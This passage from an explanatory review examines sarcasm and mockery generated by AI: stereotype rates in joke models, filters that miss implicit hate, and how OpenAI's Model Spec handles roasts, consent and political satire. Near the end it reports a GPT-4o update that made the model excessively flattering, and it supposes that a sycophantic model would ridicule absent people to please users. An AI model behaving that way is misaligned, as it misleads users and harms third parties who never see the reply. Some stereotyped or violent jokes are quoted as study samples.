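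| OLMo 2 (13B) | 60.9% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 46.3% |
| Mistral (8B) | 60.9% | 43.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |

The instruction removed a modest share of the stereotypes and almost none of the toxicity. Dogra and colleagues conclude that the harm is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes, and isn't just a style they adopt on request. Another of their measurements gives this some support. In the three OLMo models, punchlines with strong stereotypes were slightly more predictable than punchlines without any, as if the stereotype were the expected way to finish the joke. But in the other three models, they were slightly less predictable.

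Giving a model a role can also make its jokes more toxic. When Dogra and colleagues told the six models to speak exactly like a famous comedian, the average share of punchlines that classifiers rated as stereotypical rose from 55 to 59 percent, and the share rated toxic rose from 71 to 76 percent. When a language model rated the punchlines, toxicity rose by a similar amount but stereotyping hardly rose. Developers who add a comic persona to a prompt should therefore retest the model, even if it behaved well without one.

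These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones probably follow such an instruction better. But the instruction leaves the model to judge what is offensive, and one of the paper's examples shows how mild a harmful joke can look. An OLMo model finished a joke about an Irishman with a pun on "bar", which can mean a standard or a pub. None of the words is rude, but the joke depends on the idea that the Irish drink.

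### Filtering the output

A filter is a second program that scores each remark and blocks those above a set threshold. The generator can then try again or give a plain reply. Most filters estimate toxicity, roughly how insulting, threatening or hateful a text is.

Filters trained on openly abusive comments have difficulty with sarcasm because they learn mainly to detect abusive vocabulary, and a sarcastic comment such as "Syrians are king!" contains none. A filter that examines only the words also can't compare them with what the writer evidently believes.

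Vikhorev, Galimzianova and colleagues (2024), in *CleanComedy*, ran into this problem while cleaning a large collection of English and Russian jokes. They first filtered the English jokes with Detoxify, whose makers warn that it tends to flag swearing and insults regardless of tone or intent. They read the remaining jokes and found that many contained "metaphorical insults". They then used a second classifier to remove jokes that it labelled political, racist or insulting. Finally, they sorted the rest by topic and removed whole groups, including jokes about funerals, disabilities, pregnancy and divorce.

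Removing topics catches insults that a word list would miss, but it also removes kind jokes about the same topics. A widow who wanted to laugh about her husband's chaotic funeral would get no help from a program with this filter. People who judged a sample of the cleaned English jokes still found 11 percent of them toxic.

Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, tried training a filter on sarcasm first to make it better at detecting implicit hate, which expresses hostility to a group without slurs or threats. They thought this might help because sarcasm and implicit hate both hide a negative meaning behind innocent words. They first trained a language model to recognise sarcasm in about 104,000 Reddit comments, each shown with the comment it answered. They then trained it on about 21,000 tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, and finally on ETHOS, a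 set of 998 comments that mixes open and implicit hate.

The relevant measures are precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful texts that the filter flags.

| Test | Precision without sarcasm training | Precision with it | Recall without sarcasm training | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | 0.734 | 0.771 | 0.769 | 0.866 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, all hate | 0.626 | 0.670 | 0.726 | 0.730 |
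| Implicit Hate Corpus, implicit hate only | 0.504 | 0.592 | 0.729 | 0.661 |

Sarcasm training may not account for all of the gains on ETHOS. Judging by the sample sizes in the paper, the model without sarcasm training was trained on ETHOS alone, while the other was also trained on the 21,000 tweets labelled for hate.

The last row is the most relevant to a sarcasm generator. After training on sarcasm, the model raised fewer false alarms but missed 34 percent of the implicit hate, up from 27 percent. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that it had become less likely to flag remarks in general. They report an unchanged F-score of 0.596, although their precision and recall figures imply a small rise to about 0.62. Either way, a developer who cares most about stopping hurtful remarks would prefer the model without the sarcasm training, or would lower the flagging threshold of the sarcasm-trained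 model.

The published errors suggest that the model still relied on charged words. In one case, a man swore while declaring that he was gay and proud, and the model labelled his post hateful. A filter like this could block posts by the people it should protect and let through politely worded sneers at them.

Newer general language models work better as filters. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) collected jokes in English and Arabic, and seven annotators labelled each joke as safe, explicitly harmful or implicitly harmful. One implicitly harmful joke compares a wife to treasure because "You'll need an accurate map and a shovel to find her." The joke is about killing her, but a filter that looks for violent words would miss it because it contains none.

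The table shows the percentage of harmful jokes that two models from late 2025 recognised as harmful.

| Material | GPT-5.2, implicit | GPT-5.2, explicit | Gemini 3 Pro, implicit | Gemini 3 Pro, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 87.9 | 90.4 | 65.3 | 57.3 |
| Arabic text | 71.9 | 85.6 | 47.8 | 69.4 |
| English memes | 49.7 | 88.5 | 10.5 | 61.3 |
| Arabic memes | 42.0 | 47.4 | 23.3 | 43.7 |

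In English text, GPT-5.2 detected implicit harm almost as often as explicit harm, so polite wording no longer gets harmful text past every filter. Harm in memes was much harder to detect, probably because it often depends on how the words relate to the picture, and this matters for programs such as ViSP.

A high detection rate is easy to reach if false alarms don't matter. ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, caught 92 percent of the implicit harm in the Arabic text jokes, but its overall accuracy was only 56 percent. These figures imply that it also flagged about three quarters of the harmless jokes. A sarcasm generator with that filter would block most of its jokes, including harmless ones.

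The annotators' instructions also limit what any such filter can learn. Annotators had to label a joke harmful if it included sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar themes that could cause discomfort, and safe if it had none. Chandler's "You're not a very unintelligent person, that's for sure" has none of these themes, so a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would presumably label it safe.

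A filter that checks only the remark will also miss harm that comes from the situation. "That was clever" can compliment or humiliate a pupil, depending on what he has just done. Developers can fix part of this by giving the filter the whole conversation, but it will still lack facts that nobody has typed, such as that the user's classmates call him clever to torment him.

### Does less harm mean less humour?

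If hurtful jokes are funnier, developers will be tempted to weaken these safeguards. In the experiment by Dogra and colleagues, the winning jokes tended to be funnier when they were harmful. But across all the jokes, the relationship was weak. A language model's humour ratings had a correlation of about 0.10 with its stereotype ratings and about 0.21 with its toxicity ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

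The same judge labeled 81 percent of the strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, and 69 percent of the jokes without stereotypes. Its ratings were clearly generous, but a developer who discarded every stereotyped joke would still have had plenty of equally well-rated ones left.

Vikhorev and colleagues had people rate each joke's humour from 1 to 5 and say whether it was toxic or inappropriate. Each group contained 100 jokes.

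| Jokes | Humour, English | Toxicity, English | Humour, Russian | Toxicity, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected jokes before toxicity filtering | 2.72 | 26.1% | 2.77 | 20.9% |
| Collected jokes after filtering | 2.96 | 11.4% | 2.84 | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 trained on the filtered jokes | 2.11 | 13.4% | 1.68 | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1, ordinary assistant version | 2.65 | 4.0% | 2.07 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 9.3% | 2.38 | 4.7% |

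Filtering a large supply of jokes roughly halved the toxicity in both languages, and the remaining jokes were, if anything, slightly funnier. Training a model on the clean jokes worked much less well. In English, the trained model was less funny than the ordinary assistant version of Llama, and its jokes were toxic more than three times as often. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the trained model started from a raw version of Llama that had not learned to behave as an assistant, but it does show that clean examples alone are a weak safeguard.

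Both studies measured how funny the jokes were, not how sarcastic, so they don't settle the question for sarcasm, where the loss in quality could well be greater. A pun doesn't need a victim, but people tend to see ridicule as a mark of good sarcasm, so a filter that removed ridicule might lower a generator's sarcasm score even if its output was still funny. Nobody seems to have rated the same machine-written remarks for both sarcasm and harm.

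### Explaining the output

The program in *Chandler* can explain its own replies, which the paper presents as a form of "accountability".

Each explanation gives the meaning that the program put into words, such as "not competitive", and the chain of relations that links its inference about the user to the expectation that supposedly failed. For an inference about the user's character, the chain is

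condition(α, I_P) ∧ purpose(I_P, P) ∧ contrast(P, Q)

Here α is the inference, P is what the user reported, I_P is the intention to do it, and Q is the failed expectation. In the chain for a user who won a marathon, being competitive is a condition for intending to win, winning is the purpose of that intention, and winning contrasts with the expectation that she would not win.

An explanation could help the winner, who might take "definitely not competitive, yay!" as an insult, by showing her that the reply means she is very competitive. It could also protect someone who took an ironic remark about drunk driving as advice. Another advantage is that the explanation describes how the program actually produced the reply.

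But an explanation can describe Chandler's procedure correctly and still be wrong about the user. Because Chandler always assumes the opposite of the user's news, a user who has passed her exam will read in the explanation that the program "expected" her to fail. She might have shrugged off the joke alone, but the explanation makes the insult explicit.

The explanation would be even worse for the user who ran out of characters. It would say that being unintelligent is a condition for intending to run out of characters, which she never intended to do. It would also remove the reply's one advantage, that its literal words were a compliment. *Chandler* reports ratings of the replies but not of the explanations, so there is no evidence on whether people found the explanations reassuring or insulting.

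General language models can write more fluent explanations, but fluent explanations can still be wrong. Goel and colleagues found that several such models often missed critical nuances when explaining sarcastic posts. A mistake about the target would be especially unfortunate. If a program jokes about traffic and then explains that it was mocking the user's driving, the explanation ridicules a user whom the joke did not target. And a bystander who sees only a screenshot of the reply may never see the explanation.

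Explanations may be more useful to developers than to users. Before Chandler adds any irony, its inference about the user is a plain word or phrase, such as "unintelligent" or "competitive". A filter at that stage could easily recognise "unintelligent" as an insult and make the program choose another inference. This would avoid much of the difficulty of detecting hostility once it is worded politely.

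It would still miss "Good job not knowing how to write", because the inference behind that reply was flattering and only the negation made it an insult.

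## Sarcasm and roasts in public AI assistants

A developer can inspect Chandler's inference about a user before the program turns it into a joke. A general language model usually has no such step to inspect, so companies that run public assistants write rules and train the model to follow them. ChatGPT is a good case study because OpenAI offers sarcasm as a setting and has published rules with worked examples of mockery.

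### The sarcastic setting

When OpenAI first tested personalities for ChatGPT, one of the five alternatives to its usual manner was "Cynic". ITdaily's *ChatGPT Gets Personalities* describes it as a critical and sarcastic version for people who dislike excessive friendliness. By September 2026, OpenAI had renamed it "Cynical" and was recommending it to people who want entertaining replies that are "still actionable".

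The company's help page shows Cynical replies to nine requests, including the question about ants and fungi. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Request | Joke in the reply | Who or what it teases |
|---|---|---|
| How to spend a rainy day | The rain is an excuse to do the projects the user keeps putting off | The user |
| Advice before a big presentation | Nobody cares about the slides as much as the user thinks, and the user should check their zipper | The user |
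| Whether to worry about an unanswered message | The user's brain is filling the silence with a season of plot twists | The user |
| A maze game | The player will end up wondering why they didn't go outside | The user and the game |
| A ping-pong game | It doesn't require installing 300 things to move a ball | Other software |
| A space adventure game | Nobody should feed it to real astronauts, because their suits are expensive | Nobody |
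| Whether ants farm fungi | Most people can't keep a houseplant alive | People in general |
| Whether a raccoon could use a tennis racket | The user would waste months on a "strange little Wimbledon fantasy" | The user |
| How photosynthesis works | Plants that eat sunlight are showing off | Plants |

Five of the nine replies tease the user, and none mocks a particular person outside the conversation. Those five tease what the user is doing or planning, whereas Chandler's replies about what a user was like could imply that she was stupid. OpenAI picked these samples, so they show what the company wants from the setting, not how it usually performs.

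The reply about the unanswered message had the most potential to hurt because the user is anxious. It makes fun of the worrying but adds that the silence isn't "a secret referendum on your worth as a human". The joke works as reassurance, which a model can offer only if it detects that the user needs it.

Choosing the setting is a vague and long-lasting kind of consent to being teased. A change of personality applies to every chat, including existing ones. Somebody who chose Cynical on Monday because the joke about plants amused her might ask on Friday how to tell her children that their dog has died, which she never agreed to hear sarcasm about. OpenAI promises practical answers "when it matters", and a saved preference for serious replies can tone the personality down, but only if she has saved one.

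Her consent also covers only herself. If she asks for an email or a social media post, ChatGPT is supposed to match its tone to her instructions and the context, whatever personality she has chosen. So a colleague shouldn't receive a sarcastic email just because the sender enjoys sarcasm. This limit is sensible, but the builders of the early generators had no reason to consider it because their programs had only one style.

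### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI also states that changing ChatGPT's personality doesn't change its safety rules. OpenAI's main public rulebook is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* as a framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless a user explicitly asked for such content and the context broke no other rule. The rule did not mention sarcasm or ridicule, but both of its examples of mockery involved jokes.

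In one example, a user says that he hates his coworker, who types slowly. A good reply sympathises with the frustration. The bad reply calls the coworker a genius and adds, "Must be exhausting having to remember where all the keys are every time." This is sarcasm under every version of the narrow definition because it has a false compliment and a human victim. It contains no rude words, but it breaks OpenAI's rule, which concerns how the reply treats a person.

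In the other example, a user describes himself as a short, balding professor of computer science and asks for a roast, which is mockery that its target has agreed to or asked for. The bad reply is a refusal. The good reply compares his height to the growth of the inverse Ackermann function, which grows extremely slowly, makes a joke about his hairline, and consoles him that he can at least count his remaining hairs. Only the consolation is clearly ironic, since it presents baldness as an advantage. The rest is mostly exaggerated insult, so permission to roast covers more than sarcasm.

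A harder case arises if the user who complains about the slow typist has chosen the Cynical personality. He has asked for sarcasm in general, but not for sarcasm about his coworker. If the setting really leaves the safety rules unchanged, ChatGPT could tease him for timing his coworker's typing, or joke about keyboards, but it should not mock the coworker.

A separate rule banned hateful content about protected groups, including slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, instructions from the company come first, then those from developers who build on its models, then those from users. OpenAI put the rule against abuse at the user level, so a user can lift it, but put the ban on hateful content at the root level, so nobody outside OpenAI can lift it.

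OpenAI's examples of a roommate advertisement show that its protection by group covers only some groups. A model should write "no parents" if the user wants it, but should leave out "no white people". Parents, professors and slow typists are therefore protected only by the weaker rule.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new text has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms. That could help the coworker, who isn't in the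 conversation but is affected by a joke about his typing.

But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still override user-level principles by saying so, and the absolute limits are the same.

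Mowshowitz objects that when OpenAI retired most of its guidance on style, it also removed language about kindness and loving humanity. He argues that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He has a point when it comes to sarcasm, because a reply can be pleasant in tone and still make a fool of somebody. A model that treats kindness as part of its tone might reasonably drop it when a user selects a sarcastic tone.

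He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A model trained on character might base its reply on what a witty but considerate person would say about the slow typist. This could work in cases that no rule covers, but outsiders would find it harder to predict the reply or to show that the model had broken its instructions.

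### Whose consent counts

The table applies the wording of the October 2025 rules to four short requests. The results depend heavily on the target. OpenAI's own examples settle only the first row, so the other results are interpretations.

| Request | Has the target agreed? | Most relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roast me | Yes | Abuse, which the user can lift | Allowed |
| Roast my friend | The model can't tell | Abuse, which the user can lift | Apparently allowed |
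| Roast a politician | No | Abuse, plus limits on political persuasion | Apparently allowed for a general audience |
| Roast a nationality | No | Hateful content, which the user can't lift | Forbidden if it demeans people |

The professor who asked the model to roast him is both addressee and target, and he can stop the jokes by typing a word. He also chose the subjects by mentioning his height, hair and job, and the model's reply jokes only about those three. If he had typed only "roast me", the model would have had to choose the subjects itself.

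This matters more now that assistants remember earlier conversations. A model that knows about the professor's divorce could write a much sharper roast, and he might feel that he never agreed to it. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Spec, the model should use such history where it helps, without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information. A cautious model would go further and joke only about what the user mentions in the request, or ask him before using anything else.

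Consent can also be unreliable. A teenager who spends an hour describing how much she hates her face and then asks for a roast has asked for mockery as clearly as the professor did, and a model that copied the professor's example would comply. Declining because of what she said earlier seems closer to what OpenAI now means by care.

Strictly speaking, a request to "roast my friend" isn't a request for a roast unless the friend has agreed. Under the October 2025 rule, though, only the user's agreement counts. If the man with the slow coworker had added "say something sarcastic about him", the line about remembering the keys would apparently have become acceptable, though nothing would have changed for the coworker. The rule is considerate to users, who may not want unprompted contempt from an assistant, but it does little to protect the people they talk about.

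Reasonable arguments support letting the user decide whether to roast a friend. An assistant can't check whether the friend has consented. People often write mocking speeches for birthdays and weddings, and requiring proof of consent would make an assistant useless for a best man's speech. The words also hurt nobody until the user shares them.

However, users are poor judges of how their jokes will feel, since teasers tend to overestimate how well their good intentions come across. The model could easily ask where the friend will hear the jokes and what he laughs at about himself. A guest of honour who is in the room can answer back, and the speaker will look bad if he goes too far, but neither safeguard exists in a group chat that excludes the friend.

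In a passage of the 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI notes that a user might later regret sending an angry email, and says that the model can raise this without making the decision for him. The model could treat a cruel line in a birthday speech the same way, by mentioning once that a joke about the friend's failed business may be badly received.

Bullying exposes a weakness in the older examples. A user says he likes to taunt a boy at school for being gay and has run out of ideas. The model should refuse to write taunts about somebody's identity and offer to suggest jokes that put nobody down. If the taunts were about the boy being short, however, the ban on hateful content wouldn't apply, because height isn't a protected characteristic, as the professor's roast shows. The user has also explicitly asked for abuse. The model would have to refuse under a more general principle about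 harm.

A decent person would refuse both requests, because the user has said that he enjoys taunting a child. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new Spec have answers that are right for several reasons, and so teach little about difficult cases. This older example has the same problem, because it contains both a protected identity and obvious cruelty, and a model could learn that only the identity matters.

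A user might also supply an insult and ask the model to make it sarcastic, which is the task R3 performed. The October 2025 Spec allowed the model to fulfill limited requests to transform a user's own text, such as by translating or paraphrasing it, even if the result would ordinarily count as restricted or sensitive. The model could not add new material of that kind.

The condition in this rule would suit a sarcastic paraphraser well, though OpenAI didn't write it with sarcasm in mind. It would allow the system to reverse "I inherited unfavorable genes from my mother" but not to add a sentence about ugliness, which the user never mentioned. OpenAI's reason for the rule, that a user who already has a text gains little from a new version of it, is less convincing for sarcasm. It holds for a translation of an insult the user can already read, but people are more likely to pass a complaint about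 a colleague around the office if it is funnier.

OpenAI's list of protected groups names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, and ends with "etc.", so it presumably includes nationality. If it does, the ban applies to roasting a nationality, however politely the model words the joke and whoever asks for it.

A user may say that she is Belgian and wants to laugh at Belgians. She can agree to the joke for herself, but millions of other Belgians have not agreed to it, and the model has only her word that she is Belgian. Once the joke is shared outside the conversation, readers no longer see whatever affection was in her request, and someone who dislikes Belgians can post the same lines.

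This doesn't have to rule out all humour about countries. A joke that the British will queue for anything teases a habit, and few British people would feel it lowered their standing. A joke that presents a people as stupid, dirty or dishonest demeans them, and repeating such contempt can help make mistreatment seem acceptable. Many national jokes lie in between, like the OLMo model's pun about an Irishman and a bar. An assistant could still help, without guessing whether a joke is demeaning, by making fun of the national railway or the user's own attempt to cook the national dish.

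### Satire of the powerful

The case for ridicule without consent is strongest when the target is a politician. If satirists needed permission, they could mock only the politicians who didn't mind, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse. Politicians have also sought a public role, and can usually reply through a press office to an audience they already have. Where open criticism is dangerous, sarcasm may be one of the few ways to complain, as with the Turkish users who joked about the start of a sultanate.

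These arguments justify mocking what politicians do with their power. They give much less support to jokes about a minister's weight, and none to jokes about her teenage son, who has no power. Fame alone isn't enough either. A singer may be better known than the minister, but citizens don't need to hold him to account in the same way. Allowing an assistant to roast "public figures" would therefore permit more than the arguments for satire justify.

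R3's line that "Our politicians have everything under control" is satire in this sense, since it concerns how they govern. If a minister has a stammer, a sarcastic compliment on her fluent speech would be about a disability, and the ban on demeaning protected groups should stop it even though she is powerful. The October 2025 rules would seem to permit a joke about her height at a user's request, but the argument from accountability doesn't support it.

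OpenAI's limits on political content depend more on the audience than on the target. The October 2025 Spec allowed political material about a particular politician if it was for a broad audience, but forbade material designed to manipulate a specific person or demographic group. In one example, a user wants a letter that plays on his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the mayor. The model should refuse and offer a letter that isn't tailored to a particular person.

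An assistant could write a sarcastic poem about the mayor's broken promises for a local newsletter, but it shouldn't write a sarcastic letter that makes John, a private citizen, feel stupid for having believed them. Although both texts are about the mayor, the letter ridicules John.

Two further problems arise when a machine writes the satire. The first is that the model may make up the event it exaggerates, as the image system did when it accused a surfer of causing a crash. A human satirist normally exaggerates something the politician has done, and readers who know about it can see the exaggeration. A reader who doesn't follow politics could take an invented scandal for a real one. Keeping to the public record would reduce this risk and fit OpenAI's privacy rule, which lets models give information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

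The second problem is quantity. A columnist might write one mocking piece about a candidate in a week, while a campaign with a language model could produce thousands in an afternoon and make them look like the work of ordinary voters. OpenAI notes in the Spec that its usage policies prohibit generating political messages at scale. That rule restricts how people use the jokes but still lets anyone ask for one, and it seems a better answer than a ban on political sarcasm.

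### Rules and behaviour

A written rule protects people only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models keep to their makers' specifications, finds significant gaps. It cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged this. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models still did not fully reflect the new Spec, and said it was testing new ways to train them on its values.

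The GPT-4o episode involved flattery, not mockery, but a model that flatters its users can also mock other people to please them. Such a model will tend to agree with a user's contempt, and an easy way to please someone who hates his coworker is to make a good joke about the coworker. User ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, since the coworker, who has reason to object, never sees the reply.

Researchers could test whether a sarcastic setting changes only an assistant's style, as OpenAI intends. They could give the assistant a few hundred ordinary complaints about colleagues, neighbours and relatives, first with its standard personality and then with a sarcastic one, and have people count the replies in each set that ridicule the person complained about. If only the style changed, the two counts should be about the same.
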